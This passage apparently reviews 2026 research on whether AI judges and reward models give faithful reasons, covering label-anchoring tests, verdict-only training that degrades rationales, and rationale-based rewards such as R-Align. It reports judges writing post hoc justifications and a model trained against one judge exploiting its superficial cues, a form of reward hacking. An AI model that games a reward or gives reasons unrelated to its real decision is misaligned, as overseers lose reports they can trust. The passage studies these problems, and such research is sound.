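If judges bend their reasons to suit a verdict, making them commit to something before the verdict should leave less room to do so. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports an early result of this kind. Models split a question into smaller ones and answered those first. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, the final answer changed much more often than it did with an ordinary chain of thought, which means it depended more on what the model had written.

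The criteria are the simplest part of a judge's reasoning to hold constant. In one SAGE experiment, the judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers to that question. On the harder pairs, this reduced instability by 16.1%. The number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* takes this as evidence of "situational preference", in which judges without a fixed rubric apply different standards to different pairs. The result supports that idea, but most of the instability remained, and a judge can still apply a fixed rubric selectively.

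Tapwal and colleagues went further with Proof-Before-Preference, a protocol that stops the judge from changing its evidence once it has written it down. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, without giving a verdict, and quotes the passages that support each note. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes. Finally, it adds up the scores and writes a justification that refers to the notes.

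They compared this with two ordinary protocols. The baseline asks for a verdict and a short explanation. The criterion-by-criterion protocol names the same four criteria but doesn't fix any evidence. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters used all three protocols. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were about equally good. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

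The cue was a label crediting each summary to a language model or to an older program that extracts sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

- Blind shows no labels.
- Truth shows the nominally correct labels.
- Flip swaps them.
- Placebo shows official-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-After shows the swapped labels, collects a verdict, then shows the correct ones and asks again.

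When both summaries come from the same model, even the "correct" labels are not really correct, but the design still tests whether labels change the verdict.

As a stand-in for faithfulness, Tapwal and colleagues test the two conditions of cue invariance. They call a label's effect on the verdicts outcome anchoring and its effect on the explanations rationale anchoring. They start, though, from a different definition of a faithful explanation *e* for a ranking *r* of texts *X*:

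Pr(*r* | *X*, *e*) = Pr(*r* | *X*).

Under this equation, reading the explanation should not change anyone's estimate of the ranking once they know the texts. The equation doesn't work as a definition of faithfulness, because a judge that always gives the same ranking for the same texts satisfies it even when the explanation is invented. If the ranking varies from run to run, an honest explanation that praises B makes a verdict for B more likely, so the equation fails. Tapwal and colleagues don't test the equation directly, so this flaw doesn't affect their measurements.

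### Did the judges follow the labels?

The main measure of outcome anchoring compares each labeled condition with Blind:

label-following score = movement toward the favored summary ÷ all movement,

where "all movement" also includes shifts toward the other summary and into ties. The favored summary is the one labeled as the work of a language model, so it is Summary 1 under Truth and Summary 2 under Flip. The baseline judges scored 1.00 under Truth and about 0 under Flip. At first sight, they trusted correct labels completely and saw through false ones. But nothing in the texts could have told them which labels were false.

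The raw counts suggest another explanation. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each baseline judge chose Summary 1.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

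Every judge moved toward Summary 1 under both Truth and Flip. This counts as following the label under Truth and going against it under Flip, which produces the scores of 1 and 0. The verdict shift rate that Marioriyad and colleagues used is clearer because it compares the two labelings directly. Swapping the labels moved Gemma by 20 percentage points and Llama by 10, and had no net effect on the other three judges. With the criterion-by-criterion protocol, swapping them moved no judge by more than about 2 points.

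So the presence of labels had a large effect, but their content had little. Perhaps any label makes these small judges favor whichever summary comes first, although the researchers say they randomized the order. They may also have made an error in assigning or recording the labels. The paper describes the shift under Flip as following the label in one passage and moving against it in another.

The score also doesn't measure the size of an effect, because it is a fraction of the total movement. If only one verdict in 1,000 changed, and it changed in the favored direction, the score would be 1.

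### What the revision rates measure

In Reveal-After, when the judges saw the corrected labels, they changed 76–85% of their verdicts under the two ordinary protocols and 5–22% with fixed evidence. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the high rates as judges following the labels and the low rates as judges resisting them.

The counts in the table make the high rates hard to interpret this way. Under Flip, the baseline version of Mistral chose Summary 1 every time, as it did when it saw the correct labels from the start. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts after the correction, and every change must have been away from Summary 1, which the correct labels favor. Zephyr did the same 82% of the time. These judges may have treated a follow-up message as a sign that their first verdict was wrong. None of the five conditions tests this by showing the same labels a second time.

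The rates are also low because, with fixed evidence, the judges declared a tie in 82–94% of cases in every condition, and a judge that nearly always declares a tie will rarely change its verdict. If two verdicts were drawn independently at random for each judge, in the proportions it showed under Flip, they would differ 15–31% of the time. The observed rates of 5–22% are somewhat lower overall, though Gemma's 22% is higher than the 15% expected by chance.

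The tie rates are a better argument for fixing the evidence. Without labels, the criterion-by-criterion judges declared ties 71–84% of the time, which was reasonable for such similar summaries. With labels, that fell to 7–24%, and most of the other verdicts usually went to Summary 1. The fixed-evidence judges declared ties at about the same rate with or without labels. Gemma, for example, did so 937 times in 1,000 under Blind, 925 under Truth, 923 under Flip and 928 under Placebo.

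A judge that called everything a tie would pass every test of cue invariance but be useless, so these judges also need a test of whether they can still recognize a better summary. Tapwal and colleagues compared language-model summaries with much weaker extracted ones, and the judges almost always chose the language-model summaries, but the paper doesn't break this result down by protocol.

Fixing the notes also doesn't stop the labels from influencing what goes into them. In the printed prompt, the judge sees the labels while it selects its quotations. It could choose passages that make the summary credited to a language model look good, then score those passages fairly. Hiding the labels until the notes are complete would prevent this and require nothing extra.

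### Changes in the explanation when the verdict stays the same

Rationale anchoring is the more unusual part of the study. Tapwal and colleagues took cases in which the verdict was the same with and without labels and measured how much the explanation had changed. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

drift = (1 − cos(*x*, *y*)) / 2,

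where cos(*x*, *y*) is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Identical explanations have a drift of 0, unrelated ones about 0.5, and exactly opposite ones 1.

The paper reports drift of 0.75–0.81 for all the judges. Under its formula, the cosine similarities would have to be between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same pair of summaries share most of their subject and vocabulary, so their similarity should normally be well above zero. If the researchers forgot to divide by two, the similarities would be 0.19 to 0.25, which is low but more believable. The paper's other experiments use the same measure and give drift of only 0.08–0.28, so the two sets of numbers may be on different scales.

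Even correct values would need a baseline for comparison, because any change to a prompt can change how a model words its explanation. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a label would also have caused some drift.

A second measure is whether each explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favored label or of the other label. Mistral's explanations were closer to the favored label about 43% of the time and Llama's 25–35%, compared with 0–10% for the other three judges. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that Mistral and Llama adapted their language to the labels most. But for all five judges, most explanations were closer to the description of the other label. Without the same measurement for explanations written under Blind, the differences between judges could reflect their usual vocabulary.

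Haverals and Martin therefore provide much stronger evidence of contradictory reasons than these drift scores do. The judges in their study reversed their assessments of the same text when its label changed.

### Added length and more confident wording

The verbosity and confidence tests don't depend on author labels. In the verbosity test, the researchers added redundant text to one summary. In the confidence test, they made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. The table gives the ranges across the five judges for the verbosity test.

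| Protocol | Shift toward the longer summary | Drift in the explanation | Explanations that echo the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4–11 points | 0.14–0.18 | 30–55% |
| Criterion by criterion | 9–14 points | 0.22–0.28 | 48–70% |
| Fixed evidence | 0–2 points | 0.08–0.11 | 15–26% |

Judging criterion by criterion made the judges more easily swayed by length, and the results for assertive wording were similar. Listing criteria may give a judge more places to reward padding, since a longer summary looks more complete. One of the criteria was conciseness, which should have counted against padding. If the result holds, a rationale with a heading for each criterion may look more rigorous than a plain one but be more influenced by length or assertive wording.

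The prompts also raise a doubt about this comparison. Tapwal and colleagues describe the criterion-by-criterion judge as writing notes and scores before its verdict, but their printed output format puts the verdict first and the explanation second. If they used that prompt, this judge could not reason in writing before deciding, and the experiment compares two kinds of after-the-fact explanation with one protocol in which the judge reasons first. Some of the benefit credited to fixed evidence could then come from writing anything before the verdict.

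Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals, did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds, and studied only summaries. The judges they tested are also far smaller than the ones developers would now choose for important work.

### The same idea in newer judges

Xu's evidence lists are a useful comparison because they resemble fixed evidence and the study used four newer models. The judge first listed the evidence on each side without seeing the possible verdicts. It then received the list in a new conversation, with the same verdict instructions as in the ordinary version, and gave its verdict.

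Three of the four judges took a side on conflicting claims less often when they listed the evidence first. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29% to 18%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 30% to 22%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 48% to 39%. Mistral Small 4 showed no reliable change. These drops are the clearest sign that changing what a judge writes before its verdict can change the verdict, but the judges still made most of their original errors.

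Xu also checked how often the judges wrongly called one-sided evidence conflicting. For GPT-5.6 Terra, that rate rose from 9% to 20%. It avoided 17 unjustified commitments to one side but made 11 new errors in the other direction, so much of its apparent improvement came from answering "conflicting" more often. The fixed-evidence judges' tendency to declare ties could hide the same problem. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b made 14 fewer unjustified commitments with no increase in false conflicts, as would be expected from a real improvement in using evidence.

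## Training judges on correct verdicts alone

Developers usually also use reinforcement learning to train generative reward models, the AI judges that supply reward for training other models. In *verdict-only training*, the judge gets a reward whenever its verdict matches a human label, even if its rationale is poor. Several groups have measured how this affects rationales over the course of training.

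### Equal reward for sound and unsound reasons

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) prints two judgments of the same pair of answers, both written by the small model Qwen3-8B. The question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Both judgments choose A, so each would receive a reward of 1 in verdict-only training. One points out the conversion error, while the other calls the five-minute result factually correct and prefers A because it uses the standard rounded value for the speed of light.

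The training method described by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, has the judge write several judgments of the same pair, typically eight. Each judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then standardizes the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

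Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of eight judgments of the light question choose A, and three of those six find the conversion error. The mean reward is then 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43.

| Judgments | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 with the correct verdict and sound reasons | 1 | +0.58 |
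| 3 with the correct verdict and unsound reasons | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 with the wrong verdict | 0 | −1.73 |

Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a sentence that identifies the error as much as one that accepts it. If the judge chose A in all eight judgments, every reward would equal the mean and the judge would learn nothing from the pair, however bad some of its reasons were.

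Sun and colleagues put the point more generally. Verdict-only training maximizes

expected reward = average over all pairs of π(correct verdict | pair),

where π is the probability that the judge gives that verdict. The rationale doesn't appear in the formula. Two judges that are equally likely to be right earn the same reward even if one always gives sound reasons and the other never does.

This proves that the reward doesn't constrain the rationale, but not that training makes rationales worse. Sound reasons could become more common if they lead to correct verdicts more often. If checking the calculation gives the right verdict 95% of the time and judging by presentation does so 60% of the time, training will favor checking. It will favor checking only slightly if judging by presentation is right 90% of the time.

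Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the edge is small in practice because a judge has only two answers to choose from. An invalid method seldom gives the right answer to a math problem, but a coin toss picks the better of two answers half the time. Suppose a judge finds the real difference in half of all pairs and guesses at random on the rest. It is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are guesses. Shortcuts such as preferring the longer answer are rewarded even more often than random guesses. If a judge with the same overall accuracy used a shortcut that is right 65% of the time, 62% of its correct verdicts could come from the shortcut.

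To test the argument, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people choose between two answers and explain why. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points didn't match those in the human critique closely enough, so some critiques counted as flawed may have been valid in a different way. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On math problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid working.

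They had a good reason to rely on human critiques. They labeled 49 critiques by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 92% of the labels when it could compare a critique's main points with those of a human critique, but with only 73% when it had to assess the critique unaided. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 73% and 27%. AI models are apparently much better at checking whether two sets of reasons match than at deciding whether one set is sound.

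### Counting the human reasons a judge recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, turned this kind of comparison into a score called *rationale consistency*. It is the share of human experts' specific reasons that a judge's rationale recovers. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the human explanations into separate points, an average of 4.4 per comparison. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. A second model compares each human reason *i* with each of the judge's reasons *j* and gives the match a score *s*ᵢⱼ from 0 to 1. For one comparison,

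rationale consistency = (highest total of *s*ᵢⱼ over all one-to-one matchings) / (number of human reasons).

The final score is the average over all comparisons. Because the matching is one-to-one, a judge can't get credit for several human reasons by giving one broad reason, such as "A ignores the instructions".

In one example, a user asks for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a limit of 100. The human reviewers preferred answer B and made four points:

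- A never mentions the name Tips.
- A uses hashtags.
- A's ads run over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The list from o3 covered every point except the hashtags and scored 0.75. The smaller model scored zero. It credited B for its emoji, its clear labels, and for describing its own ads as "Under 100 Characters", whereas o3 had compared the actual lengths.

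The same contrast appeared across the whole dataset. The two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but very different consistency. Even the best of the 19 models tested scored only around 0.4 on consistency.

A score of 0.4 means that the judge missed more than half of the reasons the human reviewers gave, not that 60% of its own reasons were false. A true and important reason that no reviewer mentioned doesn't raise the score. The prompt for splitting the human explanations also limits GPT-5 to problems and errors, so accurate praise for the better answer may have nothing to match. The human reasons are sometimes debatable too. In the ads example, the reviewers took Tips to be the name of a product, but the user might have wanted ads for a piece of advice.

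A result from Sun and colleagues helps explain the low scores. They asked GPT-4o to list the issues that should matter in a comparison, without giving an overall verdict. On 500 human-annotated examples, it found only 30% of the issues in the reference. People and models evidently list different issues even when the model hasn't given a verdict, so a low score alone isn't a sign of post hoc justification.

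The score is at least stable. Replacing the model that does the matching with DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the results. Judges also ranked in a similar order on a second set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). These checks rule out some kinds of measurement error, but they can't show why a judge reached its verdict.

### Reasons before and after training

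Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 judge only on whether its verdicts were correct and measured its rationale consistency again. Consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on the HelpSteer3 comparisons (a 16% relative drop) and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing (30%). In a parallel run that also rewarded the judge for recovering human reasons, the reward for correct verdicts changed in almost the same way over training. The judge could therefore have learned to pick the right answer without losing its better reasons.

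The type of reason changed even more than the score. DeepSeek-R1 labeled the flaws in each reason, including one-sided praise, where the judge praises one answer without comparing it with the other. This flaw appeared in 17.8% of reasons before training and 62.0% after. Reasons about style alone became more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the answers. Vague statements such as "Response B is more detailed" displaced reasons that cited a specific passage or error.

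Wang, Wang and colleagues found similar language in their own verdict-only judge, which relied heavily on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". Its critiques of one test set contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for a judge also rewarded for matching human critiques. They didn't compare either judge with the original model, so it is unclear whether verdict-only training shrank the vocabulary or the other reward enlarged it.

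According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, the rise in one-sided praise suggests that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. Post hoc justification would produce such praise, but so could a careful comparison of the two answers if the judge reported only the result. "B tells the reader when to put the eggs in cold water" is one-sided praise even if the judge wrote it after noticing that A gives no such instruction. If the judge compares the answers in hidden thinking, its list of reasons may not show the comparison.

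A judge can also score low while giving accurate reasons. One of their examples compares two lists of moves for a video game character. Before training, the judge recovered one of three human reasons, and after verdict-only training it recovered none. Yet the trained judge had correctly noticed that the worse answer misspelled the character's name and wrote "novelists" where it meant "movelist", but neither reason was on the human list.

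The paper calls correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which is misleading. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it pursue other goals later. The paper cites work on that idea, but its experiments don't test whether the judge has such goals or intends to mislead anyone. The reward is enough to explain the results, since a correct verdict gets the same reward whether the judge justifies it with vague praise or a careful comparison.

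### Correct verdicts with rejected rationales

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ask a narrower question, which is whether the rationale names the decisive reason. Their measure, *spurious correctness*, is

correct verdicts whose rationale fails the check / all correct verdicts.

To check a rationale, Gemini 3 Pro reads a reference judgment, identifies the factors that decided it, and rejects the rationale if it doesn't explicitly name them. In a made-up example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge's verdict counts as spuriously correct if it correctly picks the more sympathetic answer but its rationale cites the bulleted list the advice is in.

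They used HelpSteer3 and two other sets of answer pairs, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, which have labels but no human explanations. The table gives the results for ten of the judges they tested.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
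| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
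| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

These judges are within six points of each other in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but their spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. RRM-32B, a specialized reward model trained to predict preference labels, has the highest rates. Lai and colleagues report that models that think before answering have lower rates. This is true of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had higher rates with thinking on all three datasets.

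Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on all three datasets, but it also wrote the reference judgments and graded the rationales. A model that judges the same two answers twice will probably mention many of the same points both times, so its low rates partly measure its own consistency. This can't explain the whole ranking, since GPT-5 with thinking comes second on every dataset, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

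The references are a bigger problem. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer had won and instructed it to explain why. If Gemini found no important difference, it had to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. These references are post hoc justifications by design, and a judge fails the check if it doesn't give the same justification. The references for HelpSteer3 have a better basis because Gemini wrote them by merging the explanations of three human reviewers.

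Lai and colleagues had people regrade the rationales for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Measured against the human decisions, Gemini's grading had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.90. A grader that accepted every rationale would score about 0.75 if people accepted about 60% of them, as Gemini did for this judge. Gemini's grading is therefore useful but imperfect. The check doesn't cover the quality of the references or how Gemini grades its own rationales.

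They also acknowledge that several lines of reasoning may support the same verdict, so the check could reject valid rationales. They think this seldom happens, because the strongest models have very low rates and must therefore be converging on the same reasons. But Gemini wrote the references, and strong models could agree with each other without agreeing with people.

Other measures of the same judges give much worse results. The check in *R-Align* found wrong reasons behind 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, while Wang, Wang and colleagues put the figure at 26.1%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 5.6% also looks far better than the highest rationale consistency any model achieved on comparisons from the same dataset, which was around 0.4. These results are compatible, since a rationale can name the decisive reason and still leave out most of the other points that people made,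 but they show that the share of verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons depends on how it is measured.

### Mixed results from a second training experiment

Lai and colleagues also gave verdict-only training to two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives the result before and after training. The last column shows the share of all pairs for which the verdict was correct and the rationale passed the check.

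| Judge and test set | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Correct with accepted rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% | 39.5% → 40.4% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% | 62.4% → 66.1% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% | 34.1% → 33.5% |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% | 44.5% → 40.1% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% | 70.2% → 62.5% |
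| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% | 41.1% → 35.6% |

The larger judge got worse, with its spurious correctness rising by 7 to 9 points on each dataset while its accuracy hardly changed. The last column also fell on every dataset, so the increase can't have come only from new correct verdicts with bad reasons. The judge must have lost accepted rationales that it used to produce.

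The smaller judge's spurious correctness hardly changed, falling slightly on HelpSteer3 and rising slightly on the other two datasets. On RewardBench 2, verdict-only training increased the share of pairs the judge got right with an accepted rationale from 62.4% to 66.1%. One would expect this increase if sound reasoning sometimes helps a judge reach the correct verdict and so earns more reward.

Verdict-only training can probably degrade rationales, given the 14B result and the drop in rationale consistency that Wang, Liu and colleagues found. The 8B result is evidence that it doesn't always. Nobody has established why the results differ. A model's size, its training data and how good its reasons were before training could all matter, and random variation between training runs may account for the smaller changes.

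### Equally accurate judges, different trained models

Bad reasons would matter more to developers if they led to bad training. Lai and colleagues tested whether they do, using Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two judges whose accuracies are within a point of each other on all three datasets. They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared Qwen3-8B's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the reward was +1 if the judge chose Qwen3-8B's answer and −1 if it didn't.

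The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, however, the model trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving on average, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. RRM-32B also had far higher spurious correctness, and Lai and colleagues conclude that the model trained with it had learned to exploit the superficial cues that RRM-32B rewards.

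That may be right, but the model in training never sees the judge's rationales and is affected only by the verdicts. Poor rationales can therefore do harm only if they come with wrong verdicts on the kinds of answers the model learns to write. The accuracy figures come from fixed sets of answers and could easily miss such errors. The judges also differ in size and training, so comparing two of them can't isolate the effect of their rationales.

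Lai and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing seven judges, including two trained with their own remedy. On HelpSteer3, a judge's accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the average test score of the model it trained. The share of pairs that the judge got right with an accepted rationale correlated at 0.95 with that score.

Much of that contrast depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations for the other six judges, calculated from the published results, are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for correct verdicts with accepted rationales. A gap that small across six judges is weak evidence that rationales predict anything that accuracy doesn't.

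The results for the verdict-only judges in the same experiment also fit the theory poorly. The 14B judge's rationales were clearly worse after verdict-only training, but the model it trained averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the model trained by the original judge. For the 8B judges, whose rationales were about equally good before and after, the scores were 57.6 and 58.1.

### A judge whose reasons improved

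*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding verdicts can improve rationales. Its 7-billion-parameter judge listens to two spoken translations of an English recording and decides which is better overall. It also compares them on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts, and gives reasons. The researchers first trained the judge to imitate complete judgments written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdicts.

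People who had heard the recordings compared the judge's rationales from before and after the reinforcement learning, in cases where the overall verdict was the same. They judged the later rationale better grounded in audible evidence in 11 of 28 comparisons and the earlier one in 1, and found no meaningful difference in the other 16. A split of 11 to 1 would be unlikely if neither version were better (p = 0.006), although the sample is small.

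The reward may explain why the result differs from the others. In the main version of the training, a judge with the correct overall verdict earned extra reward for correct verdicts on the separate qualities. A whole set of verdicts is harder to guess than one winner, so this reward depends more on hearing the actual differences. The judge had also just learned to cite specific words and pauses, which gave the reinforcement learning good rationales to build on. Huo and colleagues didn't test either explanation directly.

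Their results also suggest that relying on people's preferences is risky. Another of their judges wrote rationales about 50% longer than those of a comparable judge, and listeners preferred the longer ones more often. But this preference appeared mainly when the judge with longer rationales was wrong about at least one quality or when both judges had chosen the wrong winner, so the extra detail may have made bad judgments more persuasive.

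### Human reasons and the judge's own reasons

Neither rationale consistency nor spurious correctness measures faithfulness. They compare a rationale with a person's reasons, or with reasons that Gemini wrote on a person's behalf, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to such comparisons applies to both.

If a human reviewer rejects answer A in the egg example because it muddles the steps, a judge that picks B for its length gets full marks for citing the muddled steps and none for citing length. Sun and colleagues' method scores rationales without a human reference, but they say it doesn't establish whether the rationales reflect the judge's actual decision process.

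The decline after verdict-only training therefore has two possible explanations. The judge may still decide on the same grounds as before but no longer report them, because careful reporting earns no extra reward. Its rationales would then be less faithful. Or it may now decide on superficial grounds and report them accurately. If it has learned to reward style and writes more about style, its rationales have become more faithful even though its judging has become worse.

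Testing the judge with planted cues, such as padding or formatting, before and after training would help to tell these explanations apart. If its verdicts become more sensitive to style and its rationales mention style more often, the training has probably changed how the judge decides. If its verdicts respond to the cues as before but its rationales turn into general praise, the training has mainly changed what the judge writes.

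## Training judges on their reasons as well

When training rewards only the verdict, a judge gets the same reward for careful reasons as for careless ones, so the obvious remedy is to reward the reasons too. Several groups tried this in 2026. Their methods differ in who decides what counts as a good reason and in how much reward a correct verdict gets when its reasons are bad.

### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

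Wang, Liu and colleagues turned rationale consistency, their measure of how many human reasons a judge recovers, into a reward. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. It earns

reward = verdict score × average precision,

where the verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. To calculate average precision, take each reason on the judge's list that matches a human one and find what share of the list up to that point matches. Then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons.

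Suppose human reviewers gave four reasons, and three of the judge's five reasons match them. If the matches come first, second and fourth on the list, average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.69. If they come third, fourth and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. The judge therefore gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first. But an unmatched reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the score, so the reward does little to stop a judge from ending its list with false claims.

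Training with this reward raised rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.372 on the HelpSteer3 comparisons. On creative writing, where different people had written the reasons, it rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. Verdict-only training lowered it to 0.168, so the reward prevented that decline, but the judge learned little about why people prefer one story to another. Some of the larger gain on HelpSteer3 probably came from learning which points that dataset's reviewers tend to raise.

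One-sided praise made up 62.0% of the judge's reasons after verdict-only training, but only 0.05% when the judge was also trained on reasons. The human reasons it learned to match list only faults, so it would stop praising the winner even if it still chose one without comparing the answers properly.

The verdicts improved as well. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. These percentages are consistent with a set of 350 pairs, in which case the judge would have got 22 more pairs right: 12 in knowledge, eight in coding, two in reasoning and none in mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter judge improved more, from 70.0% to 79.1%.

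Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Such a judge might list the faults that people found in answer A and then choose A. The judge wrote its reasons first, so this result shows that reasons can come before a verdict without controlling it. Multiplying the two scores encourages the judge to make its reasons and verdict agree, but it can also do that by choosing the verdict first and writing reasons to fit.

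### Paying only when both are right

In R-Align, a method by Lai and colleagues, a judge scores 1 if its verdict is correct and a second model finds that its rationale names the factors that decided a reference judgment. Otherwise it scores 0.

For the question about how long light takes to travel a given distance, six of eight sampled judgments chose the right answer, and three of those six found the conversion error. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from verdict-only training. The last column is for a milder rule that gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict plus a bonus, here 0.5, for sound reasons.

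| Judgments | Verdict only | All or nothing | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with the correct verdict and sound reasons | +0.58 | +1.29 | +0.96 |
| 3 with the correct verdict and unsound reasons | +0.58 | −0.77 | +0.11 |
| 2 with the wrong verdict | −1.73 | −0.77 | −1.61 |

The all-or-nothing rule discourages a correct verdict with bad reasons as strongly as a wrong verdict. The bonus rule still slightly encourages it, although a bonus of 1 would turn the +0.11 into −0.16. Both rules also let the judge learn from a pair when all eight verdicts are correct, as long as some of the rationales are better than others. (Lai and colleagues used a training algorithm that doesn't standardize rewards in this way, so the figures illustrate their rule and not their exact training.)

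Spurious correctness is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale failed the check. On HelpSteer3, the 14B judge's spurious correctness was 40.0% before any training, 46.9% after verdict-only training, and 29.2% after R-Align. The 8B judge's was 44.6% after verdict-only training and 34.6% after R-Align. The judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 was nearly the same with either method, so most of the change was in their reasons.

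Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference judgments for both the training data and the test. During training, the cheaper gpt-oss-120b compared the judge's rationales with these references. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reproduce Gemini's reasons. Most of the training references are also post hoc justifications, and R-Align rewards judges for reproducing them.

Lai and colleagues then used each judge as the reward for training a copy of Qwen3-8B. The table shows averages of their published scores. The math, science and coding column covers four tests with checkable answers, and the general column covers three tests that AI judges score. The last column also includes a test of instruction following.

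| Judge that supplied the reward | Math, science and coding | General | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.2 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, verdict only | 59.5 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 62.5 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, verdict only | 61.9 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 63.4 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

The R-Align judges produced better models than the verdict-only judges of the same size. On the general tests, this might partly be because the AI judges that score them share Gemini's preferences. That can't explain the results in math, science and coding, where every trained model did worse than the original but those trained with R-Align judges declined less. These differences are only 1.5 and 3 points, and random variation between training runs could account for some of them.

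### Bonuses for agreeing with people

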